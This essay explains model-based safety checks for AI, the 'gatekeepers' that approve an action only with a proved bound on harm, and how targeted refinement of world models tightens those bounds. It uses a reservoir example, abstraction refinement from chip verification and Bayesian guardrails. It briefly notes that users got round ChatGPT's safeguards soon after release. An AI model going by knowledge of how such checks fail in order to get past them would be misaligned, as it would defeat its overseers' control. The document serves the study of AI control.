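# The limits of local refinement in safety checks that rest on world models

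## Safety checks that rest on a model of the world

A model-based safety check uses a mathematical description of the world to work out what an AI system's action could lead to, and then allows or blocks the action. Engineers already run such checks on aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know the surroundings well or can control them. Some computer scientists now want to extend the method to far more capable AI systems with a wider scope. They object that current testing can find faults but never show that none remain. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They ask instead for a proof of safety, or at least a proven limit on the risk, and call the family of methods that could provide one "guaranteed safe AI".

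### World model, specification, verifier

The design has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of what may happen after a given action. A safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of harm. A verifier is a procedure that tries to prove that the action meets the specification in the world model.

In an invented example, an AI runs a reservoir above a small town. A storm is two days off, and the AI proposes to open a sluice and lower the water by a metre to make room for the rain. The world model describes how the river below rises when the sluice opens and how the banks respond. The specification allows at most a 1 per cent chance that the release floods a house or breaches the embankment. The sluice opens only if the verifier can prove that the chance is within this limit. Otherwise it stays shut, whether the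 release is dangerous or is harmless but the verifier could not prove it.

Without a world model a verifier could only check relations between what goes into the AI and what comes out of it, and a flood is neither. In the formal version that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the world model is a function *m*, which takes the present state of the world *s* and an action *a* and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy (a rule for choosing actions) in a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the policy passes if the result lies in a permitted range. For one action and one step, the number that counts is

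max { *p*(harm) : *p* in *m*(*s*, *a*) },

the highest chance of harm under any distribution in the set. A safety bound is a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, so here it is any figure that the verifier can prove to be at least as large as this maximum. The action goes ahead if the bound lies at or below the ceiling.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, uses "gatekeeper" to mean a system that admits only actions with such a proof. The proof may come from an untrusted AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. The checker needs a certificate, which is a set of facts or a mathematical object that suffices to establish the verdict.

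The specification is also hard to write, because "harm" has no agreed formal definition. For example, a release of water that adds nothing to a flood already on its way should perhaps not count against the AI. In version 2.0 of the ARIA plan, published in May 2026 and again titled *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The reservoir's specification is of this kind, since it counts only the damage the release causes.

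### Soundness and over-approximation

Any model of a river valley leaves out nearly all of the valley's detail, but a proof about the model can still hold for the valley if the model errs only by allowing things that can't happen there. A world model is a sound over-approximation when it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more.

The exact condition compares two routes. Give every real state one or more coarse descriptions, such as "water between 40 and 41 metres". On the first route, let the real system take a step and then describe where it has ended up. On the second, describe the starting state and then take a step in the coarse model. The coarse model is sound if the second route can reach every description that the first can reach. (When the steps are random, the comparison is between probabilities and no longer between lists of outcomes, but the idea is the same.)

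Suppose no course of events in the model floods the town. Every real course of events has a counterpart in the model, so no real one floods the town either. When the model includes probabilities, its highest chance of harm is at least as high as the real chance, so any upper limit on the chance of harm in the model also applies to the real valley.

A sound check never approves an action whose risk exceeds the ceiling, but it may refuse many whose risk does not, because its model can include events that could not happen. For example, a model that specifies only that the inflow lies between 0 and 50 cubic metres a second has to allow a leap from 0 to 50 within a minute, and may therefore include a flood that no real river could produce. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for some rules about what a language model may output, no amount of engineering can eliminate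 mistaken refusals.

The verifier must be sound relative to the model, meaning that the true probability in the model never exceeds the bound the verifier proves. Dalrymple and colleagues put this at level 9 on a scale of verifiers that runs from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). The model must also be sound relative to the world, which no proof inside the model can establish. Their most ambitious suggestion is to derive world models from the laws of physics and verify each simplification made along the way. Even then the laws would not be enough, because whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to discover. Their definition therefore asks for over-approximation only "if feasible", which is a large concession for a method meant to provide guarantees.

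### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

The world model returns a set of distributions because it has to express two kinds of uncertainty. The familiar kind comes with a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of heavy rain, which the model can use in its calculations. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the kind to which nobody can responsibly assign a single probability. In that case the model lists the possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the safety check must hold for every one.

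A lock-keeper downstream of the reservoir may leave the gates open or shut. Releasing water has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a flood if the gates are open and a 1.5 per cent chance if they are shut. If good records showed the gates open nine days in ten, the overall chance would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.33 per cent, and the verifier would approve the release. Without such records, the verifier has to use 1.5 per cent and rejects the release. This caution blocks an action that was probably fine, but it protects the town against a lock-keeper whose habits differ from the records, or who shuts the gates because the water has started to rise.

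Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for people in general. They note that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and probably unreadable. A list of everything a person might do is crude, but an auditor can understand it. They would treat other highly complex systems the same way, and their first reply to the objection that chaos makes accurate world models impossible is also to build uncertainty into the model. The drawback, as with the lock-keeper, is that each possibility added to the model without a weight can only raise the safety bound or leave it unchanged.

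### A bound on harm from competing theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) construct the set of possibilities from data. They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world that fits the evidence. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. A vote could go wrong because the correct member may be in the minority. But if the committee always adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member offers, its estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's.

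The mathematics uses a countable collection of theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for any action in any context. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule updates this to a posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior times the probability the theory gave the data. The main assumption is that the true theory is in the collection and has a prior above zero.

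The first result applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The posterior then concentrates on the true theory. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. The result does not establish how much data is enough. The assumption of independent draws also doesn't fit an AI that acts, since its actions change what it observes next.

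The second result, which is the one that matters here, does not assume independence. The argument starts with a small number δ, the chance one is willing to accept that the guarantee fails.

1. Consider the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. On average it does not rise over time, whatever the data look like.
2. A positive quantity of that kind has at most a chance δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.
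3. Rank the theories by posterior, and call a theory plausible if its own posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it.
4. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then, by step 2, the true theory stays plausible for ever, again with probability at least 1 − δ.
5. The highest harm probability among the plausible theories is therefore an upper limit on the true one, at every moment and for every action.

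The method combines the two kinds of uncertainty described in the previous section. It uses probabilities to choose which theories to consider, but the check must then hold for every chosen theory, regardless of its probability.

The bound's weak spot is α, because nobody knows the true theory's prior and so can't be certain that α is small enough. As more theories share the prior, α has to be smaller, and more of the outlandish theories count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues tried the bound on a toy problem with 1,024 equally likely theories, where 95 per cent confidence would require an α below about 0.00005. An agent that did not know which theory governed the rewards chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and any reward above a fixed threshold set off an explosion that killed the agent. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but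 earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected almost none, and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

They list this overcaution as an open problem. However much data arrives, some simple theory may fit all of it and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Another of their open problems bears directly on local refinement. A theory that explains everything is too large to compute with, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong.

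By 2026 the ARIA programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to general verification tools and was focusing first on cybersecurity. Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely than before. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a predictor that could serve as a guardrail, but does not provide a finished implementation. Its guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior and does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to missing data.

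### A true bound that approves nothing

Back at the reservoir, leave the lock-keeper out of it and suppose that three theories about the valley are in play. Each began with a prior of one third. After years of measurements they stand like this for the proposal to lower the water by a metre:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: the embankment is firm and the river channel is clear | 0.90 | 0.1% |
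| B: silt has narrowed the channel | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| C: a weak layer of clay lets the embankment slip when the water behind it drops | 0.02 | 30% |

Theory A is true, so the release is safe by a wide margin. With δ at 0.01, α must be below 0.01 × ⅓, or about 0.0033, so we use 0.003. Theory C, with a posterior of 0.02, easily counts as plausible. The safety bound is therefore 30 per cent, and the check blocks the release because the ceiling is 1 per cent.

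Averaging over the three theories would have given 0.72 per cent, and the release would have been allowed. But the average would be the same if C were true, which is the case the bound protects against. The operators could also raise α until C is excluded, but that requires an α above 0.02 and therefore a δ above 0.06, which makes the chance of a failed guarantee at least six times what they had agreed to accept.

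One refusal of this kind is a nuisance, but suppose C gives a harm probability of at least 5 per cent for any release fast enough to make room before the storm. The check would still approve a slow release of ten centimetres a day, but that would achieve almost nothing in two days. A vacuous bound is a safety bound that is true but too high for the check to approve any useful action. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the ceiling and on what someone is trying to achieve. With a ceiling of 1 per cent, a bound of 1.1 per cent can be as vacuous as one of 30 per cent. The guardrail in the toy problem came close to this condition when α was near 0.

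A vacuous bound can still be unsafe, because the storm comes whether or not the sluice opens. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point about self-driving cars. They ask for a trustworthy backup system that can bring things to a safe state, because nobody can simply switch off a car's controller on the motorway.

### Ways out

The operators can do four things about their vacuous bound.

- They can refine the model. Boreholes in the embankment, and a description of its layers in place of a single line about clay, might push the posterior of theory C below 0.003. C would then cease to be plausible, the bound would fall to the 0.4 per cent of theory B, and the sluice could open.
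- They can restrict the actions, say to the ten-centimetre trickle, and start weeks earlier next time.
- They can shorten the horizon, which is the length of time over which the check follows an action's consequences. The AI gets permission for an hour and then has to apply again. This helps only if stopping after an hour is itself safe, and if the damage does not show up later.
- They can relax the specification, by raising the ceiling or by counting only floods and not slips of the embankment.

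The last three all obtain approval by lowering the demand for usefulness, foresight or safety. Refinement requires more knowledge instead. At the reservoir, little is needed because a single feature of the valley keeps the bound too high, so nobody has to model the fish, the turbines or the traffic in the town. Targeted refinement adds detail only to the parts of a world model that keep the safety bound too high, while global modelling adds detail to all or nearly all parts.

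Much of the hope for guaranteed safe AI rests on it being enough to refine only the relevant parts of a world model. Dalrymple asks for a model of "the task-relevant aspects of the real world", and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. But they also observe that a specification against harmful advice from a chatbot would require a very detailed world model, because many kinds of facts can determine whether a piece of advice does harm. An embankment is one relevant part among many that a model can leave out, but it is much less clear what a model could leave out when the specification concerns advice. It is also not clear when refining the relevant parts becomes modelling everything.

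## How targeted refinement works, and two ways it fails

Chip designers faced a similar choice long before anyone proposed gatekeepers for AI. Each extra one-bit memory cell doubles the number of possible states, so a chip with 500 cells has 2^500 of them, a number with 151 digits. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. In the 1990s, designers usually dealt with it by simplifying the design by hand before checking it, which took a lot of ingenuity. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated this work. Its method starts with a very coarse model and uses the model's false alarms to find where to add detail.

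### The loop

The simplest example in the paper is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The specification is that the light always returns to red.

1. Merge states into groups, and treat each group as one coarse state. Here green and yellow become "go". The coarse model has a step from one group to another if any real state in the first has a step to any real state in the second. So red leads to go (because red leads to green), go leads to red (because yellow does), and go also leads to itself, because green leads to yellow.
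2. Check the coarse model. If no path in it breaks the specification, no real path does either, since the coarse model is a sound over-approximation. Here the verifier finds a path that does: red, go, go, go and so on for ever.
3. Test that path on the real system. The real light can't stay in "go", because yellow leads only to red. The path is a spurious counterexample, meaning a path to harm that exists in the coarse model but not in the real system. If it had been real, the loop would have stopped here and reported it.
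4. Split the group responsible, so that green and yellow are separate again.
5. Go back to step 2. This time the specification holds.

The traffic light has only three states, so the split restores the full model, and the example shows how the loop works but not what it saves. A second example in the paper has twelve states, numbered 1 to 12 and merged in order into four groups of three, and a coarse path that runs through all four groups. To test the path, the verifier follows the real states along it. It can start in 1, 2 or 3 and go on to 4, 5 or 6, but in the third group it can reach only state 9, which has no step into the last group. The coarse model allowed the path because state 7, in the same group as 9, has a step into the last group, even though nothing on the path leads to 7.

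So state 9 is a dead end and state 7 is a false bridge, and the spurious path exists only because they share a group. State 8, the third member, is irrelevant because the path can't reach it and it doesn't lead on. The repair puts 7 and 9 in different groups and leaves the other three groups unchanged. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which covers machines under software control, splits a coarse state in much the same way, separating the part the path can reach from the rest.

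Each split adds a group, and every group contains at least one real state, so for a finite system the refinement loop must end with either a proof or a real counterexample. This guarantee covers specifications whose counterexamples are paths or loops. In the worst case, the refinement ends only when every group has shrunk to a single state, at which point a long series of seemingly local repairs has produced a global model.

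### Localization and the Fujitsu chip

Robert Kurshan was already using counterexamples this way in the 1990s. His localization reduction keeps the few components of a design that are closest to the specification, measured by which variables depend on which, and lets all the others take any value at any moment. If a counterexample turns out to be spurious, the method brings in more components. Each component is either fully in the model or left out, whereas Clarke and colleagues allow a component to be partly included. In one of their examples, two counters that each run from 0 to 2 have nine joint states, but the coarse model needs only five groups because the program only compares the counters with each other and checks whether the second equals 2.

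Their main test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The model had about 350 symbolic variables, which correspond to about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells). Two leading verifiers of the time had failed on it, one of them even after dropping every variable that could not affect the specification. The new program simplified 144 of the variables, refined its model three times, and found a subtle error that nobody had noticed.

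The loop needed only three refinements, partly because Fujitsu's engineers had already cut the design by hand from 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600, and about 200 variables stayed in the model at full detail. The loop also ended by finding an error, which requires only one real counterexample, whereas ruling errors out would have required a proof. The gains varied on smaller designs. For a model of the PCI bus, which connects the parts of a computer, the time to check ten properties fell from 2,343 seconds to 546, while a couple of the easiest designs gained almost nothing.

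### Refinement with probabilities

A safety bound on a river needs probabilities, and merging states makes them less precise. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists states and actions and gives the probability of every next state for each state and action. But if one coarse state covers every water level between 40 and 41 metres, the chance of a flood in the next hour depends on where in that band the water stands, so the coarse model can give only a lowest and a highest probability. A model with such a range on every transition is called an interval Markov decision process. To find the worst case, the verifier lets an imaginary adversary choose any probabilities within the ranges, as long as they add up to 1.

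Suppose the AI at the reservoir asks to open the sluice for two hours while the river below is in a band called "middle". The table gives invented ranges for the first hour, before and after splitting that band.

| In the first hour the river | Whole middle band | Lower half of the band |
|---|---|---|
| falls to "low" | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| rises to "high" | 0 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.02 |
| floods | 0.005 to 0.03 | 0.005 to 0.006 |

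In the second hour, a high river floods with a probability between 0.02 and 0.10, and a low river doesn't flood. With the whole middle band, the adversary gives "flood" its maximum of 0.03 and "low" its minimum of 0.90, which leaves 0.07 for "high". The worst case is 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.037, or 3.7 per cent. The best case is about 0.5 per cent. The ceiling of 1 per cent lies between the two, so the check is inconclusive.

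The middle band keeps the bound high, so it is the one to split. More detail about the high band would not lower the bound enough, because even if a high river flooded with a probability of only 0.02, the worst case would still be above 0.03. If a gauge shows that the river is in the lower half of the middle band, the worst case falls to 0.006 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.008, and the sluice can open without any refinement of the high band.

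Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, built a loop of this kind. It sorts the coarse states into those that meet the specification, those that fail it and those still undecided. It then compares the best case with the worst and splits the regions where a split is most likely to narrow the gap. Dutreix and Coogan chose this over calculating in advance a grid fine enough everywhere, because such grids tend to be very fine and take a lot of computation to work with.

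*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much computation an interval model can need. Its tool builds the model from a simulator and a limit on how far apart two nearby starting points can end up after one step. In one benchmark, a car has to reach the top of a hill. The car is fully described by its position and speed, yet the model has 250,501 states and about 32 million transitions. With 1,000 simulated steps for each state and action, a laptop built the model in 28 seconds and solved it in four minutes, but the result guaranteed only that the car succeeds with a probability of at least 0.055. In simulation, the car succeeded in all 1,000 runs. With 100,000 simulated steps for each state and action, the model took 17 minutes to build and the bound rose to 0.974. Each bound holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. The tool fixes its grid beforehand and samples every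 cell equally, so these figures show the computation needed without targeted refinement, for a system much simpler than a river valley.

### Testing at the dangerous moments

Concentrating on the parts that matter has also helped in road tests of self-driving cars, though there it produces an estimate, not a proof. American drivers crash about twice in every million miles. Showing that an automated car does as well takes hundreds of millions, sometimes hundreds of billions, of miles of ordinary driving, nearly all of it uneventful. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, surrounded the car under test with simulated vehicles trained to drive dangerously at selected moments.

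Most of the time these vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, when a cautious measure indicates that a crash is possible within the next second or so, a neural network sets the probability that one of them cuts in or brakes. The network trains only on these moments. In a preliminary experiment, where the only aim was to cause crashes, this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and a network that trained on every time step learned nothing useful.

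A car in such traffic crashes far more often than it would in ordinary traffic, so the researchers correct the count. They multiply each crash by the probability of those manoeuvres in ordinary traffic, divided by their probability in the test. If a manoeuvre happens once in 10,000 chances on the road and once in 10 in the test, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. In a simulation of short highway trips, the raw crash rate was about 20,000 times the natural rate, and the corrected rate agreed with the natural one. The method needed 91,000 test drives where ordinary simulation needed 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. On 25-kilometre trips the speed-up was 940 times. The researchers then drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million each for ordinary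 testing, a speed-up of about 100,000 times. In all these comparisons, the target was an estimate accurate to within about 30 per cent.

None of this proves an upper limit on the risk. A sound limit may be too high but never too low, whereas an estimate may be either. The correction is right on average only if every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic also has some chance of happening in the test, and a crash that never comes up adds nothing to the estimate. One variant of the training produced crash rates that were too low. The tests also varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, and left out factors such as the weather. Feng and colleagues suggest that formal methods could help identify the critical moments, but leave that to later work.

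### The smallest repair is hard to find

Once the loop has found the right group to split, it still has to choose how to split it. Ideally, it would make the coarsest split that removes the spurious counterexample, because creating the fewest new groups keeps the model small. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding this split is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every large problem of this kind in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

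Bystanders make the task difficult. Suppose a temperature can be hot, warm or cold, and that in some situation hot is a dead end, cold is a false bridge and warm is a bystander. Hot and cold must go into different groups, but warm can join either. One such choice is easy, but with many values and variables, a value may be a bystander in one situation and a dead end in another, and each choice restricts the rest. The task resembles seating guests at as few tables as possible when some refuse to sit together, and the proof works by translating such a seating problem into a refinement problem.

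Without bystanders, the best split is easy to compute, so the program treats every bystander as a false bridge. The resulting split always removes the counterexample but may create more groups than necessary.

The theorem describes the worst case for a single split after a single counterexample, and the loop can still reach a correct verdict. But needless groups add up over many rounds, and a model that is too large can prevent the verifier from reaching a verdict, just as one that is too vague can. This can happen even when a few well-chosen distinctions would have been enough.

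### A vocabulary that is too poor

The proof that the loop ends depends on the system being finite. A program that counts with whole numbers of any size has infinitely many states, so the loop describes them with a list of facts, such as "x = 0", and puts two states in the same group if the same facts hold in both. To refine the model is to add a fact to the list. Everything then depends on which facts the loop is able to consider. Take this short program:

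```
x = 0, y = 0
repeat any number of times:  add 1 to x and 1 to y
while x is not 0:            subtract 1 from x and 1 from y
if y is not 0:               error
```

The error can't happen, because x and y rise and fall together. But suppose the loop can add only facts that compare one variable with one number.

| Round | Spurious counterexample | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no steps up or down, then error | x = 0, y = 0 |
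| 2 | one step up, one step down, then error | x = 1, y = 1 |
| 3 | two steps up, two steps down, then error | x = 2, y = 2 |

In round 2, for instance, the coarse model records only that neither variable is 0 after the step up. This allows x = 1 and y = 7, and one step down from there gives x = 0 and y = 6, which is an error. Adding the facts x = 1 and y = 1 rules this out, but two steps up and two down then lead to the same kind of error. Each round only moves the problem up by one number, so the rounds never end. On a real computer, where x has 64 bits, they would end in theory, but at a million rounds a second this could take more than half a million years.

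The single fact x = y is enough for the proof. It holds at the start and every step preserves it, so it is an invariant, and it implies that y is 0 when x reaches 0. Someone who saw only the growing list of facts would wrongly conclude that each value of x mattered separately.

Clarke and colleagues were aware of the danger. For two variables that each run from 0 to 2, they count 262,144 ways of assigning the nine joint states to four coarse ones. Only 64 of these treat the variables separately, and none of the 64 can express x = y. Their program therefore takes its first facts from the conditions in the code, including those that relate one variable to another. This works if the programmer happened to write the needed relation as a condition, but the program above contains no such condition.

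Interval models have a similar weakness. For example, a plant might release gas that harms people if the wind blows towards one half of the compass. In a simple version, the compass has ten sectors, five of them harmful, and there are ten equally likely weather patterns, each of which narrows the wind direction to two neighbouring sectors. Two patterns can reach any given sector but neither is certain to, so each sector's probability ranges from 0 to 0.2. The adversary can put 0.2 on each of the five harmful sectors, which makes the bound on harm 100 per cent, although the true figure is between 40 and 60 per cent. With a thousand sectors and a thousand patterns, each range shrinks to between 0 and 0.002, but there are 500 harmful sectors, so the bound is still 100 per cent. Adding sectors doesn't help because the intervals omit the fact that each pattern's share of the probability must land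 in one of two particular sectors.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) proved in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that this can happen on uniform grids when a system drives neighbouring states apart. In their counterexample, the bounds on the probability of success stay at 0 and 1 however fine the grid. The remedy is to record probabilities for clusters of states as well. They tested both kinds of model on a heating system that had to bring a room to about 21 degrees. Over eight rounds of refinement, the model with plain intervals didn't improve, while the model with clusters brought the upper and lower bounds to within 2 percentage points of each other, with 1,280 states. On a heating problem from the same source, Badings and colleagues could prove nothing with plain intervals, even from 100,000 samples for each state and action. Adding bounds on blocks of neighbouring states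 raised the proved chance of success from 0 to 0.738. Finer division can even do harm. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (2026), which covers a related kind of model, gives an example in which narrower intervals do not reduce the error, and only conjectures that the error eventually vanishes.

A poor vocabulary can also make a local split require a lot of computation. *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (Bryce, Musliner and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with deadlines, where a coarse state covers a range of clock readings. The established method gives each coarse state a single pair of probability bounds. If the best course of action varies within the range, the method has to split the state and rebuild every transition that leads into it. The states before it relied on the old bounds, so they may need splitting too, and this can continue back to the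 start. The paper's method keeps the state whole and gives it separate bounds for different parts of the range. It also searches forward from the start, so that it refines only what the question depends on.

On one model of the FireWire connection standard, the established method needed 86,380 coarse states and 73 rounds of refinement. The new method needed a graph of 37 nodes, and tripling the deadline did not change that number. Most of the 86,380 states came from how the older method described the problem. Comparing the counts slightly overstates the new method's advantage, since one node may carry many pairs of bounds, but the new method was also up to 108 times faster across the benchmarks.

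## What it means for uncertainty to be concentrated or spread

Some large models can't be shrunk the way the FireWire model was, and need thousands of refinements no matter how well they are described. To tell the two kinds apart, an analyst has to count only the unknowns that affect the verdict.

### Uncertainty that can change a verdict

Decision theorists measure information by what it changes. The value of a fact is the gain from learning it before deciding:

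value of a fact = (average, over the possible answers, of the best expected payoff given that answer) − (best expected payoff now).

Uncertainty is decision-relevant if resolving it could change the verdict on an action. If every possible answer to a question leads to the same choice, learning the answer has zero value for that decision.

At the reservoir, theory C (a weak layer of clay) had a posterior of 0.02 and kept the safety bound at 30 per cent. Suppose that opening the sluice would prevent £2 million of storm damage on average, and that boreholes would show for certain whether the clay exists. There is a 98 per cent chance that they find none, in which case the bound falls to 0.4 per cent and the sluice opens. The boreholes are therefore worth 0.98 × £2 million, or £1.96 million, before the cost of drilling.

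Resolving a large uncertainty may not change the verdict of a safety check. Perhaps nobody knows the number of fish in a reservoir to within a factor of ten, but that number doesn't affect whether the town floods. Uncertainty can also be spread through every part of a model without affecting the verdict. Nobody can predict where each of billions of raindrops will land, but the water level depends only on the total rainfall. A model that is vague in every part may therefore still give a clear verdict, so its vagueness is not evidence that every part needs refining.

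Some facts are useful only in combination. If the embankment has two suspected layers of clay, ruling out one leaves the bound at 30 per cent, so drilling into either is useful only if someone also drills into the other. The definition therefore has to cover sets of facts. A part of the model matters if it belongs to a set where resolving every part could change the verdict, but resolving only the other parts could not.

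### One part or a hundred

Suppose the safety bound on an action is 10 per cent and the ceiling is 1 per cent, so the excess is 9 percentage points. Suppose also that a verifier gets the bound by adding up a limit for each part of the model. This works because the chance that at least one of several accidents happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

A bound of 10 per cent does not indicate whether the uncertainty is concentrated in one part of the model or spread across many. In one model, a single part contributes 9.2 points and everything else contributes 0.8. If closer study shows that this part is harmless, the bound falls to 0.8 per cent and the action passes. In another model, 100 parts contribute 0.1 points each. Showing that one of them is harmless lowers the bound only to 9.9 per cent, and the action does not pass until 90 have been shown to be harmless.

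A usable measure is the share of the excess that the best *k* refinements remove:

R(*k*) = (starting bound − lowest bound that *k* refinements can reach) ÷ (starting bound − ceiling), capped at 1.

Uncertainty is concentrated if R(*k*) reaches 1 while *k* is still small compared with the number of parts, and spread if it reaches 1 only when *k* is close to that number. The table adds a third model, in which the bound is a maximum rather than a sum, as in the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed. If the risk is 10 per cent under each of 100 theories, refuting 99 of them leaves the bound at 10 per cent.

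| Refinements | One part of 9.2 points | 100 parts of 0.1 point | Highest of 100 theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 11% | 0% |
| 50 | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| 90 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The measure depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 5 per cent, the hundred-part model needs only 50 refinements. It also depends on what counts as a part, because calling the whole valley one part can make any model look concentrated. Counting the hours of measurement or the states added to the model is safer than counting refinements. In the third model, one borehole might refute forty theories together, so the right unit there is the investigation.

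The example also assumes that a refined part turns out to be harmless. If each refinement only halves a part's contribution, the first model needs six refinements of its single large part to get under the ceiling, while the hundred-part model needs 340. For systems whose states vary continuously, a similar measure is the near-optimality dimension, which describes how fast the number of regions that still matter grows as the search becomes finer.

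Nobody can calculate R(*k*) without knowing how the refinements will turn out, but the first few rounds give an indication. If ten rounds have each removed 0.1 point and the gains stay steady, the remaining 8 points will take about 80 more rounds, which the practitioner can compare with the number of parts. Another sign is where the spurious counterexamples occur. They keep occurring in the same few parts when uncertainty is concentrated, but if it is spread, each one tends to run through a part that no earlier one touched.

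A bound that doesn't move while the model keeps growing is harder to interpret. It may be a maximum over many theories, or the vocabulary may be too poor to express a needed fact, such as x = y in the short program. That program also produced a new counterexample in every round, so it is worth looking for a relation between the parts before concluding that the uncertainty is spread.

### Certificates and questions

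The theory of Boolean functions has an exact version of the distinction. A Boolean function takes *n* yes-or-no facts and returns a yes-or-no verdict. Here the facts could be whether each part of a system works, and the verdict could be whether the system is safe.

*On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019) defines two measures that matter here. The first is certificate complexity. A certificate is, roughly, the set of facts that someone who already knew everything would have to show a sceptic to prove the answer, and certificate complexity is the number of facts in the smallest certificate for the input that needs the most. The second is decision-tree complexity, which is the number of questions that someone who starts out knowing nothing must ask in the worst case, using the best strategy, when each question may depend on the earlier answers.

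The number of questions is never smaller than the certificate complexity, because the answers that settle a verdict form a certificate. *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (2010) lists both among measures that are polynomially related, meaning that each is at most a constant times a fixed power of any other. To see why these two are related this way, suppose every safe system has a certificate of at most *s* facts and every dangerous one has a certificate of at most *d*.

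1. Pick any certificate of danger that the answers so far still allow, and ask about all its facts. That takes at most *d* questions.
2. Every certificate of safety must disagree with it about at least one fact, since otherwise a system could be safe and dangerous at once. So the questions have covered at least one new fact from every certificate of safety that is still possible.
3. After at most *s* such rounds, no certificate of safety has any facts left to ask about, and the verdict is settled.

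The total is at most *s* × *d* questions. If both kinds of certificate have at most five facts, 25 questions are enough, however many parts the system has. So when both kinds are short, a targeted search is guaranteed to exist, though working out which question to ask next can still be computationally hard.

Some functions require reading every input in the worst case. One example is "no part fails", where the system is safe only if all *n* parts work. One failed part is enough to prove danger, but a proof of safety has to cover all *n* parts, because any part left out could have failed. *Decision Tree Complexity versus Block Sensitivity and Degree* (2022) defines certificate complexity separately for each verdict, and for this function it is 1 for danger and *n* for safety. Someone who checks the parts in turn may find *n* − 1 of them working and still have no verdict.

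A gatekeeper needs a proof of safety, which takes more work than testing for faults. The refinement loop had the easier task with the Fujitsu chip, because it was testing for faults.

Engineers can sometimes reverse the asymmetry. If harm occurs only when all *n* barriers fail, showing that one barrier works is enough to prove safety, while proving danger requires showing that all *n* fail. The hundred-part model is between these two cases. Showing that 90 parts are harmless is enough to approve the action, and showing that 11 parts contribute 0.1 point each is enough to refuse it. In the worst case, the analyst checks 99 parts and finds 89 harmless and 10 harmful, so the last part has to be checked too.

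Parity, where the verdict depends on whether the number of "yes" facts is odd or even, is worse than "no part fails". With "no part fails", each part found to work reduces the remaining risk, but with parity the facts reveal nothing about the verdict until all of them are known. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has 100 switches, and flipping any of them turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the probability that the lamp is lit stays at exactly one half until the last switch is checked. Looking at the lamp would settle the matter, so the uncertainty is spread only for someone who has to check the switches one at a time.

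A probability calculation shows how common such functions are. Suppose a coin toss decides the verdict for each of the 2^100 combinations of 100 facts. A certificate of 92 facts leaves 8 open, so the tosses for all 256 combinations of those 8 would have to agree. The chance of that is about 1 in 6 × 10^76. There are fewer than 10^39 possible certificates of this size, so almost certainly none works and every certificate has at least 93 facts.

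Nearly all conceivable functions are spread, and concentration comes from structure. Spread uncertainty need not be the normal case in practice, because people design dams and aircraft rather than assembling them at random, and in most machines each part affects only a few others. But someone who expects a few refinements to be enough should be able to name the structure that makes them enough.

### Refining the most informative part first

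The obvious strategy, which computer scientists call greedy, is to refine the part with the largest expected gain, look at the result, and repeat. This is optimal in the hundred-part model because the gains add up. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) identifies a much broader class of problems where the greedy strategy is close to optimal.

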